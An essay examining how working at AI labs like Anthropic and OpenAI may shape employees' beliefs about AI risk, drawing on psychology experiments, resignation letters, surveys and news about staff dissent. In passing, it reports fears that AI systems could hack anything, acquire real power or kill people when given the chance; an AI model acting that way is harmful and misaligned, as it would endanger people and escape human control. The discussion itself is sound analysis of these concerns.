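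Sacher and colleagues found some evidence that Anthropic staff and the public have different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. When the researchers put people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. People can report time savings from their own experience, without relying on their chief executive's forecast. But they are bad at estimating how long a task would otherwise have taken, and staff at a company that sells AI may be inclined to overestimate the savings.

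In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic staff therefore seem to reason about the labor market in much the same way as the other group, but from a higher estimate of what AI will be able to do. This is mild evidence that they don't absorb a whole worldview at work, though they could still have absorbed the estimate there.

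Selection alone could produce the entire gap, because people who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply to Anthropic than people who think it is overhyped. Employees' jobs and education also differ from the public's, so AI specialists at other organizations would be a better comparison. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" gap between the public and AI experts in Pew's surveys. That gap was mostly about whether AI would do good, but it suggests that a difference in outlook isn't unique to one company.

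Experts outside the labs may still be less confident than Anthropic's staff. *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes a repeated survey, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. But this figure is a poor basis for calling Anthropic's staff overconfident. The scenario requires far more than one Nobel-level discovery, since in it AI develops new cures for cancer, outdoes every human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A commenter also argued that the summary misreported what the experts had said.

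The staff may be right, but that would not show how they reached their view. The public has moved a little toward them. The share of US adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult asked again in September.

Because Anthropic surveyed its staff at a single point in time, the 91% could include people who arrived with that expectation, formed it from what they saw at work, or picked it up from colleagues. Breaking down the answers by length of service would help separate these groups, and Anthropic has hired so quickly that it should have plenty of recent recruits to compare with longer-serving staff. If people in their first month already gave the same answers as everyone else, selection would be the most likely explanation. If they were much less confident, the cause could be experience at work, talk among colleagues, or the departure of doubters.

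At least one recruit, Carlsmith (2025), publicly set out his perspective on his new employer about two weeks before he started work there, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent years leading research into whether AI would arrive soon, advance fast, have big effects and turn out badly, so any agreement with his new colleagues largely predates the job. If his views have since changed, readers can compare them with what he wrote in November 2025 and ask which new evidence or argument accounts for each change.

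## How advocacy and self-interest change beliefs

When new evidence or arguments don't explain an employee's change of mind, the employee may have come to believe what they spend their time arguing for, or whatever makes their own work look worthwhile. Researchers can test the effect of arguing by telling people which side to take. They can't assign people to careers at random, so the evidence on self-interest at AI labs comes mostly from what employees have written about themselves.

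### Fifteen minutes on one side of a debate

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used the random assignment of sides in competitive debating to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. In each round, after being assigned to argue for or against the motion, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another after it.

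The surveys asked about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the passport-free Schengen area did Britain more harm than good. They could win money for accuracy. The chance of winning the prize was

1 − (R − r)²

where r is the probability the debater gave and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This rule rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely has a 76% chance of the prize if they say so, and only a 60% chance if they claim to be certain.

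Debaters were assigned to sides at random, and before anyone knew the motions, the two sides' answers were the same on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart, because each side had become more willing to believe the facts that suited it. Debaters also became about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, though the evidence can't have favored both sides.

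An hour of hearing opposing arguments did little to close the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides. The gap was 5 points after the debate, and at the online tournaments about 80% of it remained the next day. Debaters could list more opposing arguments than before, so they had been listening. Disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that the debate kept reinforcing people's assigned sides but not their politics, since many were arguing against their own political views. If the same holds at a lab, an employee who hears a critic while defending the company may learn less than one who reads the same critic alone.

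The researchers attribute part of the effect to preparation. Debaters think up more arguments for their own side, then don't fully account for having looked for them. A recruit who spends a month writing answers to hostile questions about the company could make the same mistake. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side, so a lab that promotes its most convincing spokespeople may end up promoting people who believe the company's position.

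Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. This is weaker evidence that debaters answered honestly than it seems, because they lose very little under the payment rule by distorting their answers slightly. A debater who shifts an honest answer by 3.5 points lowers the expected value of a 50-euro prize by about 6 cents. Some debaters may have shifted their answers out of team spirit. However, the gap was still there the next day, which counts against this explanation because by then they had argued about other motions and were answering questions they had already answered before the first round.

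The effect was only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, and it was smaller among more experienced debaters (about 4 points, compared with 10 for the others). It could be larger for lab staff, because they argue the same side for years, while debaters may change sides several times in a weekend. But it could also be smaller, because a safety researcher has usually thought hard about AI risk before anyone asks them to defend a company, whereas few debaters can have had firm opinions about an obscure polling figure.

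### Describing a man to someone who likes him

Employees also adjust what they say to suit the listener. In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes studied how this affects the speaker. Students read about a man whose behavior could be interpreted kindly or unkindly. His refusal to change his mind, for example, could be seen as persistence or stubbornness. The students then wrote a description of him for someone who supposedly knew him and either liked or disliked him.

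The students wrote kinder descriptions of the man for listeners who liked him. Later, they remembered the original text as closer to their description than it was, and their opinion of him had moved in the same direction. The effect grew over the following weeks. Students who learned the listener's opinion but never wrote a description did not change in this way.

In later experiments, Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues found that speakers' memories followed what they had said when they adapted their message to reach a shared understanding with the listener, but mostly didn't when they adapted it to earn money or to amuse. A newcomer who plays down a doubt to a respected manager may therefore be more likely to lose the doubt than one who plays it down to a reporter. This extrapolates far from experiments in which students described strangers, and nobody has tested it on beliefs about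 AI.

### One dollar, twenty dollars and 4,898 essays

The best-known explanation for such changes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they think. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid some of them to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterward, the students, in groups of 20, rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to 5. Those paid $20 gave ratings 0.4 points higher than students who had not lied, and those paid $1 gave ratings 1.8 points higher. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good excuse for lying, while students paid $1 could ease their discomfort only by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting.

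Applied to AI labs, this theory predicts that employees who can say "I do it for the money" don't need to believe in the mission, because the pay already justifies their work. The pressure to believe would be greatest for those who took a pay cut or promised to give away most of their shares. This prediction conflicts with the view that high salaries corrupt people's judgment.

It is unclear how far to rely on dissonance theory. Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated one such experiment from 1983, which had only ten students per group and had found an implausibly large effect. They recruited 4,898 participants at 39 labs in 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after being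 reminded that they were free to refuse, some were simply told to write one, and the rest wrote about something neutral. The theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those who were simply told to write, but the study found no significant difference. People who wrote against their own opinion did move toward the position they had defended, compared with those who wrote the neutral essay.

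Defenders of the theory objected that even people given plain instructions felt moderately free, so both groups may have felt dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported even higher feelings of freedom in that group and were still taken as support for the theory. They claim only to have cast doubt on one of dissonance theory's main methods, not to have refuted the theory. The replication also didn't test the effect of payment, so the 1959 result could still be right.

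The shift among everyone who argued against their own view is more relevant to AI labs than the dispute over whether having a choice matters. It fits the results from the debaters, and it suggests that an employee whose manager tells them to write the case for a policy may move toward it about as much as one who volunteers. There is good evidence that arguing for a position changes people's beliefs a little, but much weaker evidence that discomfort causes the change.

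Advocacy and self-interest often go together. Schwardmann and colleagues summarize a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche in which 99 people played a game about financial advice. Those who earned a commission for recommending one investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He quit around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he describes a form of self-interest that has little to do with money.

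Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects altruistic people, and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if staff think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, they will also think it is good to keep it ahead. A compromise on safety can then look altruistic if it protects the company's lead, and a sacrifice can look irresponsible if it lets a rival overtake it. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong a reason Anthropic needed to risk falling behind.

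This justification works only if the rivals are worse. The more charitably Anthropic's staff view OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds, so Zarkesh worries that the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors. He felt this personally. He writes that people whose identity depends on being altruistic find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. That possibility became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's worries.

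He also found it hard to notice a bias that his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared. Even while he was questioning Anthropic's effect on the world, he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence in favor of the conclusion one wants. He saw it only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to 凤凰网, relaying a Business Insider story. But he had not realized that distrust might be turning Anthropic's most important potential partners into enemies. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as saying that his earlier view of Sam Altman was "far too cynical".

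Zarkesh thinks the same reasoning helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites the end of its commitment to pause as a concession to competition. He believes Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on answers from Anthropic's models. He adds that the company's hawkish attitudes toward its competitors and China have held back cooperation.

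Yet he credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He also praises its recent unilateral sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He now thinks the case for Anthropic's existence doesn't depend on a low opinion of its rivals, and that the company is in an extraordinary position to do good.

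Those sacrifices also complicate his account of the strategy. If belief in the company's goodness always favored staying ahead, Anthropic would not have delayed its own model. The earlier changes may have innocent explanations, such as the lack of regulation. But their direction should raise suspicion, because each one let Anthropic do more of what would keep it competitive.

People who have an incentive to distrust rivals may still be right to distrust them. Anthropic's founders worked with Altman for years, and Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes. At least some staff also seem aware of a possible bias. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report in The Information, people at Anthropic have joked that Amodei suffers from "Sama derangement syndrome" ("Sama" is Altman's nickname).

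OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity scores shows how hard it can be to recognize this bias in oneself. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, because labs guard these numbers closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. But he concedes that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may expect a limit based on it to help it compete. Anthropic could therefore have good reasons to object. Zarkesh worries that almost any way of pacing AI development will face reasonable objections, and that Anthropic's staff may be unable to tell whether they find them convincing because they are sound or because the company would lose its lead.

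### What Joe Carlsmith expected to happen to him

Joe Carlsmith described similar dangers in November 2025, before he started a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. In his post about the move, he listed ways the job might distort what he thought or said, and what he would do about them.

| Distortion he expected | His safeguard | What the safeguard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what he could say in public | Anthropic approves only his writing about his work there; he would see a real loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave | Informal pressure and lack of time |
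| An echo chamber | He had already published his core views, and planned to keep in touch with people who hold other views | He declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues |
| Salary and shares | He would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving, and with his shares losing value | He still gains if the company does well |
| People taking his job as an endorsement | He published his disagreements with the company | Many people will see only the job title |

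The experiments give some support to forming opinions before taking a side. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated a settlement in an imaginary lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence disagreed more about what a judge would award than pairs who read the evidence first. A later replication found an effect about half as large. Carlsmith had done his reading before he joined, but many recruits first read the evidence closely as employees.

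Carlsmith's financial safeguard is weaker. A commenter on his post asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, when his job might lead him to conclude that releasing or further training a model was unsafe. Ideally, someone in that position would not lose a fortune by saying so, and even someone who could afford the loss would still have money at stake.

These arrangements also don't remove the discomfort that Zarkesh describes. A person can have ample savings and friends in every camp and still hate the thought that their work is making the world worse. Carlsmith responds to this by resolving that if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he will, he hopes, simply admit that he messed up and leave. This resolution should be easier to keep because he made it in public and never claimed to be sure of his choice, but he first has to notice that he has reached that conclusion, which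 Zarkesh's experience suggests may be the hardest part.

Some readers thought the bias had already affected Carlsmith. One commented that the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and accused him of contorting his reasoning to take a job he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith had probably just weighed the arguments differently. Readers can't tell from the post which is true, because it could have been written by a sincere person with mixed evidence or by someone rationalizing a decision.

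### Alarm and the decision to continue

Many people with a large stake in AI companies give alarming estimates of the risk, although one might expect self-interest to make lab employees complacent. Tobacco executives, for comparison, did not exaggerate the risks of smoking. Carlsmith put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. Amodei, whose wealth depends on Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of a very bad outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called racing toward recursive self-improvement risky and was open to binding rules that might slow every company down.

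Warning about the dangers of AI can also cost a company money. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, one of its safety researchers said the company believed that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The warning might have complicated the share sale, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Earlier in 2026, a director suggested a publicity campaign about benefits such as new medicines, and Amodei refused on the spot. These are good reasons to believe that people who raise the alarm about AI are sincere about the danger.

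Reasons to trust lab employees' estimates of AI risk are much weaker reasons to trust their judgment that their lab should carry on, which depends on comparing the risk if it continues with the risk if it stops. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if Anthropic continues and 30% if it stops and leaves the frontier to others. Continuing then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and the employee can be both frightened and proud of the job. Now suppose they learn that the other labs are more careful than they had thought, and revise the figures to 23% and 22%. Both estimates are lower than before, but continuing now raises the risk by 1 point.

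An employee who wants to feel good about the job needs to believe that the world would be worse off without their lab, but has little need to lower their estimate of the danger. Owning shares in the lab creates the same pressure, because the employee loses money if the lab stops, whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50%. Nobody can observe the difference between a 25% and a 30% chance, so wishful thinking can shift these estimates without contradicting any known fact.

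High estimates of danger may even make the work more attractive. If Anthropic's presence removes a fifth of the risk, it lowers a 5% risk by 1 percentage point and a 30% risk by 6 points. Someone who wants to do the most important job in the world therefore has a motive to prefer the higher estimate.

In his post, Carlsmith argued that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence did not justify the risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it anyway. Still, he tentatively judged that Anthropic did more good than harm. In a footnote, he warned that people can also use this justification as an excuse to be part of the action. According to the news site Vesti.az, Jacob Coxon said his former colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger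 well but thought the company had to continue because others would.

Selection could produce this pattern without any motivated reasoning. People who think AI is harmless have less reason to join a company known for warning about it, and people who think the company makes the danger worse tend to turn down its offers or resign. The remaining staff will mostly be people who are alarmed about AI but think the company should continue. Carlsmith held both views before he started, although he published them after deciding to take the job.

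Self-interest can be used to explain both complacency and alarm, so the explanation risks fitting any belief unless it makes predictions that could fail. If self-interest biases how staff compare their lab with its rivals, staff at different labs should disagree more about which lab is the most careful than about how dangerous AI is, and each group should tend to favor its own lab. A researcher who moves between labs should change their mind more about the two companies than about the danger. If staff are following the evidence, good news about a competitor should make them less sure that their own lab has to stay ahead. If they accept the news but immediately find another reason to stay ahead, motivated reasoning is a more likely explanation.

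### People who leave have motives too

Zarkesh's change of mind roughly fits this account. He now thinks better of OpenAI and worse of Anthropic's effect on the world, and he still wants the industry to slow down for safety. But he is one person, and leaving gave him interests of his own. He gave up a senior job at a company that he says few people quit, so he may want to believe that the company doesn't do good, just as people who stay may want to believe that it does. He says his reservations grew stronger after he left, which could be because he had better information or because he wanted to believe he had made the right decision.

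The people he talked to after leaving may not have been a balanced sample either. Employees of rival labs have their own reasons to think Anthropic is too suspicious of them, and reporters tend to be interested in critics. He also became an advocate by writing an open letter, and the experiments with debaters suggest that preparing a case strengthens belief in it, whichever side a person is on. None of this makes him wrong, and anyone can assess his argument about incentives without trusting his motives. He also concedes more to Anthropic than someone seeking revenge would.

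Researchers could rely less on such testimony by asking staff at each lab to privately estimate the chance that a competitor will take certain steps within six months, such as publishing a safety test or delaying a model. Suppose Anthropic's staff gave OpenAI an average chance of 20% across fifty such steps. The staff would have been measurably too pessimistic if OpenAI took half of them, but correct if it took ten, even if their low opinion of OpenAI was also convenient for them.

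## When only the stated belief changes

Arguing for a position, or wanting to think well of one's own work, can change what an employee believes. A job can also change only what the employee says, as it did for a while when Vendrov kept his doubts to himself at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has lost a doubt or is hiding it, because the person gives the same answers either way. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have tried to tell the difference by varying who will see the answers.

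### Kelman's three questionnaires

In the spring of 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, the psychologist Herbert Kelman played a recorded interview to Black first-year students at a college in a border state. The guest argued that even if the court ended segregation, some private Black colleges should stay all-Black to preserve Black history and culture. Every student heard the same argument, but Kelman varied who was supposedly making it.

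The students then answered three similar questionnaires. They signed the first, knowing the guest would see it, and filled in the second anonymously right afterward. The third came a week or two later, from a different researcher in a different setting. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) used the pattern of answers to separate three ways of accepting influence.

| Process | Why the person goes along | Guest who should produce it | When agreement should hold up |
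|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To win a reward or avoid a penalty | The head of a foundation that controlled the college's funds | Only while the guest will see the answers |
| Identification | To keep up a relationship with a person or group they value | A prominent student leader | While the guest is on their mind, even if nobody is checking |
| Internalization | The claim fits their own values and ways of thinking | A history professor who was an expert on the subject | Weeks later, in another setting |

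The results matched these predictions. Agreement with the foundation head dropped as soon as the answers were anonymous. Agreement with the student leader persisted in anonymous answers but faded by the third questionnaire, and agreement with the professor lasted. The experiment covered one opinion, one short recording and a couple of weeks, far less than a career would involve. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes how Kelman later extended the model to influence in long-term relationships.

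A recruit at an AI lab who praises the race to the top only when a manager is listening is complying. In identification, the recruit admires their colleagues, wants to be one of them, and may say the same thing sincerely to anyone for as long as they work there. An anonymous staff survey would not detect identification, since Kelman's second questionnaire didn't either. Researchers would have to ask again after the recruit had left, or at least somewhere that did not remind them of work.

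Internalization, in Kelman's sense, is also different from learning. People internalize a claim when it fits what they already value, and a false claim can fit those values well. Someone who joined a lab to protect humanity may readily internalize the premise that the lab protects humanity.

### Doubts that nobody voices

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, and "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows or believes. The second is closer to the case of AI risk. In a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, he showed how social pressure can hide widespread opposition, which can then surface suddenly.

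His example also applies to a lab. Suppose ten researchers all privately think their team should stop training a certain model, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first researcher speaks up alone. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so a visitor would count one dissenter. Now suppose one of the researchers with a threshold of 2 has a bad week and needs only one other person to go first. That researcher becomes the second to speak, which prompts a third, then a fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have objected. Nobody's opinion of the model has changed, and only one person's threshold has.

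The number of people who object is therefore a poor guide to how many would like to. Kuran adds that once the majority has switched, people who were happy with the old position have a reason to claim that they had always doubted it.

Silence also misleads people inside the group. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately doubt something, and each takes the others' silence for conviction. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied this among Princeton undergraduates in 1993. Asked to rate comfort with drinking on campus on an 11-point scale, students on average put themselves a little above 5 and the average student at about 7. Students can't all be less comfortable than average, so many had misread the others, presumably because they saw one another drinking cheerfully at parties and heard few complaints.

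In one of the four studies, Prentice and Miller followed students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed everyone else thought, while the women's did not. In another, students who felt more out of step with their peers on alcohol also felt more alienated from the university, even though they were wrong about being different. The men's shift matters most for AI labs, because it suggests that people can come to sincerely hold a belief that nobody held very firmly before. Newcomers who mistake their colleagues' polite silence for agreement may adopt the view themselves. The comparison is limited, though, because drinking is a matter of taste and manners, while researchers have evidence about AI besides their colleagues' reactions.

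A lab could look for pluralistic ignorance by asking staff how likely they think a claim is and what they think their colleagues' average answer will be. If their own answers average 0.15 and their guesses average 0.3, staff are overestimating how likely their colleagues think the claim is. No lab is known to have published such a comparison.

### Fluency without agreement

Some newcomers sound like insiders because they are good at working out what insiders think. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (2024), a study of employees at a technology company by Richard Lu, Jennifer Chatman, Amir Goldberg and Sameer Srivastava, separates this skill from agreement. Value congruence is the match between the culture an employee wants and the culture colleagues report. Perceptual congruence is the match between how the employee and colleagues describe the existing culture. If an employee and her colleagues all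 describe the company as ruthless, but she hates that, she has high perceptual congruence and low value congruence.

The researchers measured perceptual congruence and value congruence with a culture survey, and used machine learning to estimate both for more employees from the language of their emails. Perceptual congruence predicted how closely people's writing style matched their colleagues', and value congruence predicted whether they stayed. This helps explain why, in the earlier email study by some of the same researchers, people who eventually quit had at first adapted their language as fast as those who stayed.

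If the result holds at AI labs, a recruit's fluency in the lab's view of AI risk is mostly a sign that they are perceptive. Staying at the lab would be better evidence that they share its values, but stock grants weaken that evidence too. Someone who privately thinks the strategy is wrong can have a strong financial reason to stay until their next batch of stock vests (becomes theirs to keep).

### More than 700 signatures

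OpenAI's staff made a striking display of agreement in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning, about 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman and then resigned. By that night, more than 700 had signed, over 90% of the staff. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to remove Altman. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal.

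Employees had reasons to sign that had little to do with the merits of the board's decision. Investors were about to buy shares from staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign much less risky. The names were also visible, so a missing one became more conspicuous as the list grew.

In December 2023 Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign, and that few really wanted to work at Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. She said that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner has an interest in this explanation because she was on the losing side of the dispute.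 Plenty of employees also admired Altman, were angry that the board had barely explained itself, or wanted to save a team they loved.

Kuran's model suggests that the order of the signatures matters. The first fifty people took a real risk because they did not know whether anyone would follow, whereas by the last fifty the risk lay in not signing. The letter resembled Kelman's first questionnaire, since it carried the signer's name and the powerful person was sure to see it. Nobody gave the signers an equivalent of his second questionnaire.

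The letter was also about who should be chief executive, and a person could support Altman's return while disagreeing with him about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, publicly called for the board to resign that weekend. He left six months later, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time. It would have been a mistake to count him as a supporter of OpenAI's strategy in November 2023.

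### Contracts that forbade criticism

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could seldom say such things freely. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

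Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises, and it released most of them from their agreements.

While the terms were in force, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence of what they thought of the company. Someone who was horrified but needed the money would have stayed as quiet as someone who was content, and because the agreement was secret, outsiders did not know to discount the silence. Anthropic had used similar terms more narrowly. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, that the company was removing them, and that people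 who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

The fear of speaking out remained after the contracts were dropped. In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published a letter asking companies to let staff warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two years later, a resignation brought a very different response. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his first shares would vest. Some critics said he had been there for six weeks.

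In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He expected AI systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

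He also compared his two employers. At OpenAI, he said, many people had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon called it hubris for a private company to start such a gamble. He was hopeful about agreements between US labs but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

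His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, since people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh has made much the same criticism.

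Current employees then backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also posted in a personal capacity. He said that employees' concern increases with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

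The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff members said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Dario Amodei said in a CNN interview on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

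### Hidden dissent or a familiar view

Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, the process in Kuran's example. On this reading, employees had been hiding their fear, and one resignation made it safe to speak. Paddo agrees, and thinks confirmation from insiders explains why Coxon's first post reached 169 million views, while Leike's resignation had reached only about 6 million.

Hubinger's record does not fit that reading well. Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years, and quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that an AI given the chance to kill people would do it. Amodei had also given high estimates of the danger for years. Even outside the labs, an estimate of 10% was not extraordinary. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent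 put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also spoken first, describing AI as entering a frightening phase only days before. By then, more than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI. If there was a cascade, it was well under way before Coxon resigned.

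His Anthropic colleagues clearly endorsed his claim that AI could kill everyone, which was already part of the company's house view. Hubinger also volunteered that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which is franker than the company's usual language but consistent with its 2023 admission that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI safe. None of the three is reported to have said that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly or should stop, although "broadly accurate" could be read to include those claims. Amodei, who had just published his first essay on pacing, agreed about the danger but rejected a halt to training.

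So the public mostly saw the organization's existing view, which already included a high risk of catastrophe, stated more bluntly than usual. The people who had misjudged what others thought were mainly outside the labs. As Newton observes, many of them had heard years of warnings and taken them for marketing. Hubinger's reply made it harder to believe that the warnings were marketing.

The executives Coxon described shared their company's fears but still toned them down in public to seem sensible. This is unusual, because employees are normally tempted to sound more loyal and more cheerful than they feel. Amodei seems to accept some of this criticism of the industry. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

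Real dissent about strategy was harder to see in September. The two OpenAI employees who wanted the labs to slow down came closest. Some researchers wanted all training of new models to stop, as reporters learned in November, but they were still anonymous in September, and Coxon had left before he spoke out. Once Amodei agreed with Coxon, later warnings were also weaker evidence of dissent. An Anthropic employee who warned of extinction on September 9 took some risk because the company was about to sell shares, but one who did so a week later was repeating the chief executive's view.

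### Talking to researchers off the record

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs for about an hour each, promising not to publish their names. She told Qureshi about the interviews on a podcast recorded in June 2026. She had asked the researchers what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics or other views on AI, said they had no idea, that it was a scary time, and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left for such a person. Sun calls this a "quiet consensus" that AI will displace a great many workers within a few years.

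The consensus is only partly private. Amodei has warned publicly about the loss of entry-level office jobs since 2025, so an Anthropic researcher who says the same to Sun is repeating a public position. The same answer from a researcher at a company whose leaders mainly promise abundance would be stronger evidence of a private view. Sun doesn't break the answers down by employer or give counts.

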